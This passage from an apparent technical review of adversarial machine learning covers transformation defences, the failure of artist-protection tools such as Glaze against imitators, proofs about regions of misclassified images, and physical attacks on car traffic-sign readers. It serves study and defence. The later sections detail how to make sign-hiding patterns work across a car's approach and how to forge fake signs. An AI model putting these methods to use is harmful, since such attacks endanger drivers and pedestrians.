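A defence of this kind transforms every input, and most inputs are not adversarial. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) describes the resulting loss of accuracy on clean images as the biggest obstacle for most such defences.

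With random resizing and padding, the networks misclassified only 0.7% to 2.7% of the images they had classified correctly without it. With cropping, total variance minimisation or quilting, the retrained ResNet-50 networks classified 65% to 70% of clean images correctly, down from 76%. The barrage of transformations reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 65%, adding a mistake on about one image in nine even without an attack.

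A defender can preserve accuracy by using mild transformations, but an attacker can easily include these in the search for adversarial examples. Harsher transformations make the search more difficult but also remove detail that the classifier needs.

Transformations can still usefully supplement another defence. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test Time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) reports that adding crops and flips to networks with leading defences made them more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Those networks were already somewhat robust, so they did not depend entirely on the transformation breaking the perturbation.

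### Detecting perturbations by their instability

A system can compare its answers for the original and transformed images instead of trusting the answer for the transformed image alone. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the system treats the input as suspicious. It might then ask a person to take over, or ignore that video frame.

The threshold is necessary because harmless changes also alter the answers for clean images. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, had this problem when they applied the method to YOLOv3, a detector used in driving software. They compared its output for each frame with its output for the same frame at lower colour precision. On clean frames, most differences involved small objects, so they gave small boxes less weight. They also raised an alarm only if the disagreement lasted for as many frames as a tracker would need to lose an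 object.

Their measure of disagreement detected attacks more accurately than a standard one in 27 of 30 comparisons, with an accuracy of about 84% in one of the better settings. If clean and attacked frames were misclassified at the same rate, that accuracy would mean many false alarms on a real road, where nearly all frames are clean.

The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade the check. The researchers inserted an adapted Carlini-Wagner attack and simple changes in noise and brightness into recorded videos. Li and Velipasalar also considered physical attacks too unreliable to fool a detector in many consecutive frames, although Chen and colleagues' posters had already done so in a car park in 2018.

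An attacker who knows about the check can search for an image that gets the same wrong answer before and after the transformation. This is EOT with only two transformations, one of which leaves the image unchanged, and it is much easier than finding an image that survives thousands of random patterns. Varying the transformation at random would make the search harder but would bring back the problems of the randomised defences.

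Instability is a sign of an ordinary perturbation, but a deliberate search for robustness removes it, and the resulting adversarial examples may even look more stable than clean images. In the original EOT experiments, the 2D adversarial images kept the attacker's label under 96.4% of random transformations, while the clean originals can have kept their own labels, right or wrong, under at most about 92%. That limit is the sum of the 70.0% that Inception v3 labelled correctly after the transformations and the roughly 22% of ImageNet images that it misclassifies even without them. The clean images would therefore have scored as more suspicious in a stability check that used those transformations.

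### When the perturbation comes first

Some artists add perturbations to their pictures to protect their style from imitation. A text-to-image model can learn to imitate a style if someone trains it further on a few of an artist's pictures. Programs such as Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth try to spoil that training by making small changes to a picture before the artist publishes it. Here the artist needs the perturbation to last, and the imitator benefits if it breaks.

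The order of events is also reversed. An attacker can study a classifier's defence before computing a perturbation tailored to it, but an artist has to publish the perturbation first. An imitator can then respond with any processing or training method, including ones developed after publication.

A general inequality describes the advantage of choosing last. Let *Q(δ, t)* be how well a model does on images with perturbation δ after transformation *t*, whether that means a classifier's accuracy or the quality of an imitation. One side picks δ to make *Q* small, and the other picks *t* to make it large. Then

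$$\max_t \min_\delta Q(\delta, t) \;\le\; \min_\delta \max_t Q(\delta, t).$$

On the left, the perturbation is chosen after the transformation is known, as in an attack on a defended classifier, while on the right the transformation is chosen after the perturbation is known, as with published art. The model does at least as well on the right. The two sides can be equal, for instance if one perturbation is the best choice against every transformation, and a protection program would need something close to that.

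Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested all three programs on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They tried four ways to get round the protection, mostly by processing the pictures with existing tools before training. For each artist, they trained a model on 18 protected pictures and used it to generate images for ten prompts. Five online workers compared each image with one from a model trained on unprotected pictures, judging both quality and style. If the protection had no effect, the workers would prefer each model's images about 50% of the time.

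With the most effective of the four methods, the workers preferred the imitation made from protected pictures more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever program had protected the work. The average was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary artists, so the method did not depend on the model already knowing a famous style. These figures are slightly below 50%, so the programs may still have had a small effect.

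Choosing the best of the four results for each prompt did better still, and beat the imitations made from unprotected pictures. But those were made in only one attempt each, so the comparison favours the imitator too much, and the results for the single method are better evidence.

Glaze lost much of its effect even when nobody tried to bypass it. Its developers' tests implied a figure of at most 10% on this scale, but Hönig and colleagues measured about 30% after training the model with a different standard script. Artists can't control how an imitator trains a model, so a protective perturbation would have to work across the whole range of methods imitators might use, just as a perturbation made with EOT has to work across random rooms and viewpoints.

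The protection varied considerably between artists. The workers were least likely to prefer imitations made from protected pictures when the model copied the artist's style poorly even from unprotected ones, so some of the apparent protection had little to do with the perturbation. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part, and the online workers may have missed differences that an artist would notice. But the workers are closer to the potential customers an artist might lose to an imitator.

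New versions of both Glaze and Mist came out after the study, and the same methods still worked on them. The researchers had told Glaze's developers about the results before publication, and the developers then released version 2.1 to resist these particular methods. Artists can use it for new work, but it cannot protect pictures that an imitator has already downloaded. Replacing the old files online does not solve this, because web archives may still hold copies, and even a few pictures with weak or no protection make imitation much easier.

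## How large the regions of misclassified images are

An image with 3,072 pixel values corresponds to a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, each with a label. An adversarial example lies close to a clean image but in a region with the wrong label. A transformation moves the point, and the example survives if the wrong region extends far enough in that direction.

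*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) describes two views of how adversarial images are distributed. Early sceptics thought that they were isolated points, which only a guided search could reach. If so, almost any change to an adversarial image would restore the correct label. Later work held that adversarial images filled large, contiguous regions.

### Why would errors follow the viewpoint?

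In October 2017, Lu and colleagues had a reason to expect thin regions. A good classifier makes few mistakes on ordinary test images, so the set *A* of adversarial images must have a low total probability. They also assumed that most adversarial images look like real ones, and so have a high probability density. If the density is at least *c* everywhere in *A*, then

$$\mathrm{volume}(A) \le \frac{P(A)}{c},$$

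which is small. Yet an attacker can find an adversarial image close to almost any clean one. They therefore pictured "bubbles" or "tubes" of wrong labels threading through the space.

The stickers that fooled a sign classifier from many positions did not fit this account. Two angles and a scale describe how a flat sign appears to a camera. As these three numbers vary, the images form a three-dimensional sheet, and the whole sheet would have to lie inside *A* for the stickers to work across all these views. Lu and colleagues asked how a network's errors could come to be organised by viewpoint.

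They considered two explanations. Training on many views of each object might give the errors the same structure as the correct answers. This would mean the network generalised better across viewpoints than across labels, and they wanted strong evidence before believing it. They preferred the simpler explanation that close cropping had removed most of the effect of viewpoint, so there was no sheet to explain.

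Cropping cannot explain why the posters that Chen and colleagues later made fooled a detector over a 61-metre approach. The explanation based on training also deserves more credit than it received. If a network ignored viewpoint completely, it would give every image, perturbed or not, the same label after a rotation as before, so every adversarial example would survive rotation. Real networks ignore viewpoint only partly, and Luo and colleagues' cropping tests suggest that this partial tolerance does more to keep objects recognisable than to keep perturbations effective.

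The attacker also does some of the organising. EOT looks for a pattern whose sheet lies among the errors, so the network needs to have only a few such sheets. A rough calculation shows what this costs. Suppose that the classifier's score is linear near the image, and that *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient for view *i*, traced back to the untransformed image. To raise the score by *c* in each of *k* views, the perturbation δ must satisfy

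$$g_i \cdot \delta \ge c \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

If the gradients for the *k* views all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the shortest solution is √*k* times as long as the perturbation for a single view. For a hundred views, it is ten times as long. If the gradients are similar, the perturbation can be shorter. *A* can contain a three-dimensional sheet despite its small volume, because such a sheet has no volume in a space of thousands of dimensions.

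### The linear account predicts broad regions

Goodfellow and colleagues would reject the assumption behind the small volume because, in their view, models fail at points that have a low probability in the data. A panda with faint noise looks like a panda, but a camera would almost never produce that exact noise. If the density *c* is tiny, *A* can be very large and still satisfy the inequality.

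The linear account of adversarial examples gives a reason to expect the regions of misclassified images to be large. A perturbation raises the network's loss if its dot product with the gradient is positive, meaning that the products of their corresponding values add up to more than zero. If the perturbation is also large enough, it fools the network. Its direction matters much more than the exact point it reaches, so errors should fill broad regions.

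Goodfellow and colleagues took a handwritten 4 and moved it steadily along the direction given by the fast method. The network's scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels held in continuous stretches over a wide range of perturbation sizes. But this is only one line through one image, and a region can be long in one direction and thin in the others.

The linear account predicts that the region is thick in most other directions too. In the example of the linear classifier with 268,203 inputs, an aligned perturbation of one level per input raised the score by about 2,682. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, random noise of the same size typically changes the score by only about 5, which is 0.01 times the square root of 268,203. If the label changes once the score has risen by 1,000, such noise will practically never move the original image into the misclassified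 region, or move it back out after the aligned perturbation has put it there.

There is good evidence that random noise rarely moves an image into the region of misclassified images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations. These classifiers misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of examples made with the fast method, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary classifier and 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples. The noisy training images evidently included almost none that would fool the classifiers.

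### Which transformations should do harm

The same reasoning gives a prediction for each kind of transformation. Suppose a transformation multiplies the image by a matrix *A* (*A* no longer denotes the set of errors) and may add a constant. For a linear classifier with weights *w*, a perturbation η then contributes *w* · *A*η to the score instead of *w* · η.

Changing the brightness does not affect this contribution, and raising the contrast increases it. Blurring can reduce it, and shifting, rotating or zooming can reverse it.

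In the four-pixel example, the ordinary perturbation (1, −1, 1, −1) raised the score by 8. A blur that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the next one, pairing the last pixel with the first, turns this perturbation into (0, 0, 0, 0). The blur leaves the EOT perturbation (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so it still raises the score by 4. The search was for a perturbation that would survive a shift, but this one also survives the blur because it is smooth.

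The 2016 test results match these predictions for brightness, contrast and blur, but not for noise. Noise should have done little harm, but it destroyed many of the examples made with iterative methods. Examples made with the fast method survived better, so the linear account seems to describe them more accurately.

Other work also finds that real networks depart from linearity. Many networks divide the input space into pieces, and the output is an exactly linear function of the input within each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its adversarial version lie many pieces apart, and that the fast method's direction crosses more boundaries between pieces than a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear account.

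The result rules out exact linearity, but the number of boundaries doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each one. A path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) raises a different objection. If networks were close to linear, one large step should work about as well as many small ones, but iterative attacks are much more effective. This suggests iterative attacks exploit bends in the function, which may also be why their perturbations break more easily.

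### Proving that every image in a region is misclassified

Sampling can suggest that a region is adversarial, but it cannot check every image in the region. In *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples* (2020), Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues set out to prove that every image in a region is adversarial. In 2022 they published an improved method called PARADE, which works as follows for one clean image and one wrong label.

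1. Ordinary attacks produce 5,000 adversarial examples within the budget. The program fits a box round them by recording the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the network gives the wrong label to every image in the box. It calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the wrong label's lead over the other labels. If this limit is never negative in the box, the proof is complete.
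3. If the proof fails, the program cuts away part of the box where the limit is negative, while keeping the sides as wide as possible. It then runs the verifier again.

The cuts have to be small because the verifier can underestimate the lead too much when the box is large. Suppose there are two pixels, each ranging from 0 to 10, and the verifier's lower limit on the lead is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 6. Its lowest value is −6, so the proof fails. Raising the lower end of the first range from 0 to 6 would guarantee success, but the program might instead raise it to 3, which removes half of the shortfall. For this smaller box, the verifier may find a better limit, such as *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2. Its lowest value is now 1, so the proof succeeds with a larger box than the cut to 6 would have left.

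An optional last step returns to the first box and cuts it with slanted planes. The resulting many-sided region contains the certified box and can be larger than it.

*Generating provably robust adversarial examples* (Dimitrov, 2022) summarises the results for changes in pixel values. The networks classified images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The last two columns below are calculated from the published sizes and budgets, assuming, as is usual, that the budgets refer to a scale from 0 to 1.

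| Network | Budget, in levels out of 255 | Regions proved | Images in the median box | Values per pixel number, geometric average | Most values the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 11.5 | 53 of 53 | 10<sup>121</sup> | 1.4 | 23 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 30.6 | 32 of 32 | 10<sup>494</sup> | 4.3 | 61 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 12.8 | 28 of 29 | 10<sup>137</sup> | 1.5 | 25 |
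| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 1.5 | 44 of 44 | 10<sup>486</sup> | 1.4 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 2.0 | 36 of 36 | 10<sup>573</sup> | 1.5 | 5 |

PARADE succeeded for 193 of the 194 pairs of image and wrong label for which ordinary attacks could fool the classifier. A simpler method, which shrinks all sides of the box uniformly, succeeded for 141. A region had to hold more than 1,000 images to count as a success, which is a low threshold, but typical regions held far more.

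### What 10<sup>573</sup> images amount to

Dimitrov and colleagues count the discrete values that each pixel number can take and multiply the counts together. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so a box with 10<sup>573</sup> images allows

$$10^{573/3072} \approx 1.54$$

values per number on a geometric average. A box of the same size would result if about 1,900 of the numbers could each take two neighbouring values and the rest were fixed. The enormous total comes mainly from the number of dimensions.

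The whole budget allows up to five values for each number, or about 10<sup>2147</sup> images. The certified box holds about one in 10<sup>1574</sup> of these. Each side of the box is on average about a third as long as the budget allows, so this fraction makes the box seem smaller than it is, just as the number of images in it makes it seem larger.

The lengths of the box's sides matter more for survival than either number. The proof covers every combination of changes within the box, but most of these changes are only a level or two. Jan and colleagues measured a typical change of about 42 levels when they printed and photographed pictures, so a photograph would move the image far outside the box. The example might still survive, because the proof gives only a lower bound on the true region and the method does not search beyond the budget.

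The proof is also much stricter than survival requires. In a test from the 2020 version, Dimitrov and colleagues drew 100,000 random images from the first, uncertified box around attacks on one handwritten digit. The network gave all of them the wrong label. A deliberate search for exceptions found 4,601. Random changes of this size would therefore almost never undo the attack, although carefully chosen ones could. The linear account predicts this result for noise, but the test covered only one image and one small network.

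The networks in the main experiments were small too. The largest had about 62,000 neurons, and the verifiers could not handle networks for ImageNet. The largest network, which gave the figure of 10<sup>573</sup>, was also the only one in these tests trained adversarially. The small CIFAR-10 network was trained normally and still gave regions of 10<sup>486</sup> images, so large regions do not depend on adversarial training.

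### Regions of rotated and rescaled images

PARADE can also prove that a network misclassifies an image throughout a range of rotations, scales and other geometric changes. In these experiments, the program starts from the clean image and searches for transformations that produce the wrong label without any adversarial perturbation of the pixels. The results are a more rigorous version of Engstrom and colleagues' finding that rotations and shifts can cause a classifier to make mistakes, but they do not show that an adversarial perturbation survives rotation.

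Across nine combinations of network and transformation, PARADE proved that 356 of 392 regions contained only misclassified images. A baseline that split the range into smaller parts without shrinking them proved this for 33 regions and took a similar time or longer. Dimitrov and colleagues used networks trained to resist small changes, because ordinary networks were too sensitive to geometric changes.

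The largest lower bound was 10<sup>599</sup> images, for CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by up to 2.5 degrees, rescaled by up to 10% and slightly sheared. The corresponding upper bound was 10<sup>1173</sup>. Both bounds count the images in a region that encloses all the possible transformed pictures. The verifier uses this larger region because it is easier to analyse. Nearly all of the images in it only resemble a transformed picture. Three numbers determine each transformed picture, so even a million settings of each number would give only 10<sup>18</sup> pictures.

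The exact transformed pictures form a three-parameter sheet of misclassified images, like the one that puzzled Lu and colleagues. A small sheet needs no special explanation. The network's scores change continuously as an image turns, so if the wrong label has the highest score by any margin, it will still have the highest score after a small enough rotation. The size of the sheet varies. Athalye's first cat lost its wrong label after a very slight zoom, while images made with EOT usually kept theirs over a much wider range.

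Dimitrov and colleagues also used these experiments to test how evenly errors fill a region found by sampling. They adapted EOT to search for ranges in which at least 90% of sampled transformations fooled the network. They found 24 such ranges, in which an average of 95.5% of sampled transformations did so. In each range, they then examined the corner nearest to the untransformed image, which was a tenth as long as the full range in each dimension. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the transformations fooled the network, and in 9 of those 14, none did.

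A corner of this size takes up only a thousandth of a three-parameter range, so the attack can fail everywhere in it without visibly lowering the average. However, the test made such failures easier to find, because the network classified the untransformed image correctly and the attack was most likely to fail in the corners nearest to that image. The printed turtle has no corresponding corner where the attack is absent, because its adversarial texture is present from every viewpoint. The result confirms that a high average can hide a block of failures, but it does not show that EOT objects usually have one.

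### The middle of a region lasts longer

A large region helps an adversarial example only if the example lies well inside it. Dimitrov and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They used PARADE to find regions for the unprotected network, took the image at the middle of each box, and measured how strong an attack it was on the smoothed network. They also measured this for the images produced by the individual attacks.

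The average individual attack had between 16% and 48% of the strength of the middle image, depending on the network. Even an attack stronger than 95% of the others had 37% to 61% of that strength. The researchers used the noise level that best suited PARADE's images for every method, so the comparison probably overstates their advantage.

They suggest that the middle images do better because a higher share of the images around them are adversarial, so noise moves fewer copies out of the region. This helps to explain why one perturbation can be more durable than another with the same budget and wrong label. The middle of a box around thousands of attacks also resembles a compromise between them, so it may lose some of each attack's peculiarities, much as averaging removed peculiarities from Wu and colleagues' gradients.

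PARADE deliberately searches for images that are robust to pixel changes, although the attacks that supply the first box do not search for robustness. The weaker individual attacks are therefore better evidence of survival by chance.

### Do newer accounts predict survival?

There are two recent theories of why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea of superposition, which means that a network represents more features (properties such as an edge or a texture) than it has neurons. The features have to share neurons, so activating one slightly activates others.

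On ordinary images the interference stays small, but an attacker can make it add up. If raising feature *i* by δ<sub>i</sub> affects a target feature in proportion to their overlap ε<sub>i</sub> (here not a budget), the total effect on the target is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta_i \, \epsilon_i.$$

As in the linear account, many small effects combine into a large one. Raising a hundred features by 0.1 each, with an overlap of 0.05, would raise the target by 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.005.

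Gorton and Lewis tested this with small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, so they used a second network to separate its activity into features. Projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the fast method raised it only to 128.

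This difference is intriguing because the fast method's examples survive printing much better. Perhaps examples that depend on more features break more easily. But the measurement used untransformed images, and the theory does not predict how interference changes when an image is blurred or rotated. Gorton and Lewis list six phenomena that superposition might explain, including the existence of adversarial examples and their transfer between models, but not their survival under transformation.

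Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images to which a network gives a particular label with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread across, using

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where each λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance in one independent direction. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in the rest, *d* is 10. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, *d* was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while for real pictures of one class it was about 10. They call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

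Their explanation of adversarial examples is that a set spread across nearly every dimension passes close to every image. In a simplified model, the set is a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of *D* dimensions, and the expected squared distance to it from a random image is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where *R* is the ellipsoid's average radius. The first term falls from about 509 when *d* is 20 to 2 when *d* is 3,060. In their simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50. That is still far more than an attack needs, since a budget of 8 levels allows a squared distance of at most 3. The simplified model therefore captures the trend but not how close real adversarial examples are.

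Measurements on 18 networks support the trend. Networks that better resisted attacks had sets with fewer dimensions, down to about 250, and the sets were further from random images. These two findings are partly dependent, because if a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, the finished samples stay nearly as scattered as the noise they started from, and that alone makes *d* high.

More importantly for survival, a set can come close to every image and still be thin. The "tubes" that Lu and colleagues imagined could pass near every photograph, yet a slight blur might move an adversarial image out of one. The distance from an image to the set determines how small a perturbation can be, but survival depends on how far the set extends beyond the adversarial image. Both of Salvatore and colleagues' predictions concern the distance or the network's resistance to attack, so they address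 only whether adversarial examples exist.

Smaller sets do not necessarily make adversarial examples more fragile. In Wang and colleagues' tests, perturbations made against adversarially trained networks transferred better than those made against ordinary ones, although robust networks tend to have lower-dimensional sets. Rotating and compressing adversarial examples from the same 18 networks would show whether *d* is related to survival.

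## Traffic-sign readers in commercial cars

Many cars on sale read road signs with a camera and show the result on the dashboard. In most of the road tests described so far, researchers bypassed these built-in readers by filming altered signs from a car and feeding the video to a classifier or detector they ran themselves. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Ningfei Wang's team tested the built-in readers. Most combinations of attack, sign and car had no effect, but two succeeded every time.

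### Thirty combinations on four cars

The team tested four vehicle models, C1 to C4, without access to their internals. They applied three published attacks to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs: RP2 (the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues) and two later attacks on detectors, SIB and FTE. On a rooftop, they drove towards each altered sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination of attack, sign and car.

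Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two, both stop signs tested on C2, succeeded in every run. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

The two percentages measure different things. The test on cars gave one result per drive, while papers on hiding signs had mostly measured the share of video frames in which the attack worked, as Ningfei Wang and colleagues noted in their 2023 simulation study.

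The 6.67% also averages very high and very low success rates, so it doesn't mean an attacker has a one-in-fifteen chance on each attempt. Someone who could hire a C2 beforehand could try several patterns and keep one that worked. But with only three runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%, using one-sided 95% limits.

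### Cars that remember signs

The researchers identify one possible major reason for the failures, which they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has read a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position. This is sensible because a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign that still applies. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore prevent the car from reading it for the whole time it could be read, while an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there may need to succeed only once.

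Memory cannot fully explain the failed attacks. In a separate test, the team found that C2, C3 and C4 have a memory for signs but C1 does not. Yet every attack on C1 failed, and the only car that any attack fooled was C2. Poor transfer probably played a large part, since the attackers made their patterns for research models and the cars presumably use different ones.

For C3 and C4, the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. In the car's final reading, an attack that worked for most of the drive and then failed briefly would look the same as one that failed throughout.

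The low speed also made it harder to hide signs from the cars. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had about six times as long to read each sign as they would have had in ordinary traffic.

### Every moment or any moment

To account for memory, the team proposed two new metrics that score the whole approach instead of single frames. SysHA, for hiding attacks, requires the attack to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. SysAA, for attacks that make a false sign appear, requires success at only one moment. If the attack succeeds with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* at moment *i*, and the *n* moments are independent, the chances of meeting these two requirements are

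$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

With ten independent moments, the results are:

| Success rate at each moment | Sign hidden throughout | False sign read at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 90% | almost always |

An attack that works half the time at any given moment will therefore almost always fake a sign but rarely hide one. Even with a 90% success rate per moment, an attack hides the sign in only about a third of approaches. A paper that reported only the 90% would greatly overstate the danger to a car that remembers the signs it has seen.

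### When the moments are not independent

Real video frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same view in almost the same light. An attack that works in one frame will usually work in the next, so ten moments are better understood as ten stretches of road than as ten consecutive frames.

Suppose the attack's success depends mainly on the weather. On half of all approaches it has a 98% chance of working at each moment, and on the other half a 2% chance. The average is still 50%, but the failures now cluster on bad days. This makes it easier to hide a sign throughout an approach, which the attack now does about 41% of the time instead of 0.1%. Making a false sign appear becomes harder, with success on about 59% of approaches instead of 99.9%.

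Failures that cluster at one distance have the opposite effect. If an attack always works at nine moments and always fails at the tenth, its average success rate is 90%, but it never hides the sign throughout the approach. An attack that fakes a sign would succeed every time with the same pattern of failures.

Two limits hold however the moments depend on one another:

$$P(\text{hide}) \le \min_i p_i, \qquad P(\text{fake}) \ge \max_i p_i.$$

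An attack that hides a sign must work from every viewpoint, so its overall success rate is at most the rate from the worst viewpoint. An attack that fakes a sign needs to work from only one viewpoint, which can happen by chance, so its overall success rate is at least the rate from the best viewpoint. A deliberate search over viewpoints therefore matters most for hiding signs.

### Strengthening the weakest distances

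In 2023, Wang and colleagues measured how often YOLOv2 missed their printed RP2 signs. The table gives the results for the original pattern and for one optimised for a car's approach. The last row treats each of the nine distance bands as one independent moment, a simplification that allows a comparison.

| Distance from the sign | Original pattern | Pattern optimised for the approach |
|---|---|---|
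| 4–5 m | 41.8% | 36.1% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 65.8% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 88.0% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine bands | 71.2% | 87.8% |
| Chance of hiding the sign in all nine | 0.65% | 21% |

The average rose by only 17 percentage points, but the chance of hiding the sign throughout rose more than thirtyfold. YOLOv2 could not find even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, but those misses no longer inflate the result, because they multiply the figure in the last row by about 1.

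To find the better patterns, Wang and colleagues changed which sign sizes the search sampled. If a sign has width *L*, the camera has focal length *f* and the distance is *D*, the sign's width in the image is

$$s = \frac{Lf}{D}.$$

A car moving at a steady speed sees a sign at a small size for much longer than at a large one. Wang and colleagues show that the number of frames in which the sign is *s* pixels wide is proportional to 1/*s*², so a width of about 30 pixels occurs four times as often as one of about 60. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally. The new search sampled sizes in proportion to 1/*s*², and only over the distances that could affect whether the car braked in time.

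Sampling in realistic proportions alone raised the simulated car's rate of running stop signs by about 20 percentage points on average, and restricting the range alone raised it by about 28. Together, the two changes raised it by around 70 points.

Optimising an attack for a wider range of sizes can make it less effective. In a simulation, Wang and colleagues compared an RP2 pattern optimised for sizes from 30 to 100 pixels with one optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. At 4–5 metres, where it is too late to brake, the wider-range pattern hid the sign 98.6% of the time and the narrower-range pattern 6.7%. Between 5 and 20 metres, where hiding the sign matters, the wider-range pattern never exceeded 6.1% in any distance band, while the narrower-range pattern ranged from 37.1% to 81.1%.

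An attack that was weak at just one range of distances could still fail to make a simulated car run a sign. An optimised FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in more than 93% of frames beyond 20 metres, but in only about 4% between 10 and 15 metres. At 25 mph, the car still had room to brake at 10–15 metres, and it never ran the sign. At 35 mph, it had to start braking about 20 metres away, and it ran the sign in all ten runs. Adding a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels raised the pattern's success at 10–15 metres to 42.1%, but lowered it at 20–25 metres from 93.4% to 23.8%. With the penalty, the car still stopped in nine of the ten runs at 25 mph.

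### Published attacks under the new metrics

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* also applied its metrics to white-box attacks, in which each pattern is tested on the research model it was made for, so poor transfer cannot affect the results. Even so, RP2 hid signs only 6.6% of the time under SysHA, and FTE only 5.2%. (The similarity to the 6.67% for commercial cars is a coincidence.) Attacks that worked in many individual frames seldom worked throughout a car's approach to the sign.

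SIB did much better, at 45.1%, so memory does not defeat every published hiding attack. But its advantage may depend on the sign and the test conditions. In the 2023 road measurements, YOLOv3 detected a printed SIB sign in at least 90% of frames in every distance band within 20 metres, so the attack could not have hidden that sign from a car that stores signs it has detected.

The metrics are also based on the assumption that a single detection is enough for the car to store a sign. If a manufacturer requires several consecutive detections, brief failures of a hiding attack matter less, and a false sign has to be detected for longer.

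### Memory compared with object tracking

A tracker also stores objects, but with the common setting that Jia and colleagues describe, it drops an object after two seconds without a detection. An attacker can therefore let the car detect a sign from far away and still make the tracker drop it later. Spatial memorisation prevents this. If the car has already stored the sign, a patch that starts to work 12 metres from it, like the one that Wu, Guo and colleagues drove towards, comes too late.

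This makes tracking a weaker defence than memory against an attack that covers the right distances. Wang and colleagues tried three tracker settings, which dropped an object after 5, 6 or 40 missed frames, with two levels of braking. At 35 mph, the simulated car ran the stop sign about 98% of the time on average with their optimised sign, compared with 18% with the original pattern. Li and Velipasalar likewise conclude that tracking makes attacks harder but does not stop one that fools the detector consistently.

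Fooling a detector does not always change what a car does, and this has since influenced how researchers design their tests. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 simulations as a reason to test attacks on real hardware with the control system running, so that each driving decision affects what the camera captures next.

A tracker can also prolong an error. It estimates each object's speed and direction from earlier frames, predicts where the object will be next, and looks for a matching box near that position. In the attack by Jia and colleagues, shifting a box slightly to one side makes the tracker estimate that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the true box may be too far from the predicted position to match.

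The false track can then last for two seconds, while the real car must be detected in 6 frames before it gets a new tracker. Fooling a single frame was enough 50% or 30% of the time, depending on how heavily the tracker weighted new detections relative to its own predictions. Making a parked car seem to enter the lane was easier than making a moving car seem to leave it. Parked cars already appear to move relative to the camera, so the false direction differed more from the direction the tracker had estimated.

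The attack gives the tracker a false position, which the tracker then preserves, so the object does not have to be hidden in every frame. Jia and colleagues tested only digital patches, in 20 clips selected from a random sample of 100 because they suited the two scenarios. The targets were vehicles, and the results do not show whether a similar attack could move or erase a road sign that a commercial car has stored.

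### Fake signs on two more cars

A test published in November 2025 took advantage of the easier task. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made posters that a car reads as road signs but most people do not. They used a text-to-image model, a program that generates a picture from a written description, and searched for pictures that minimised

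$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d.$$

The first term keeps the picture close to a description that leaves out the sign's usual features, such as "an image with a ghost on it". The second penalises the picture when a detector's confidence in the chosen sign falls below the level needed to report it. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

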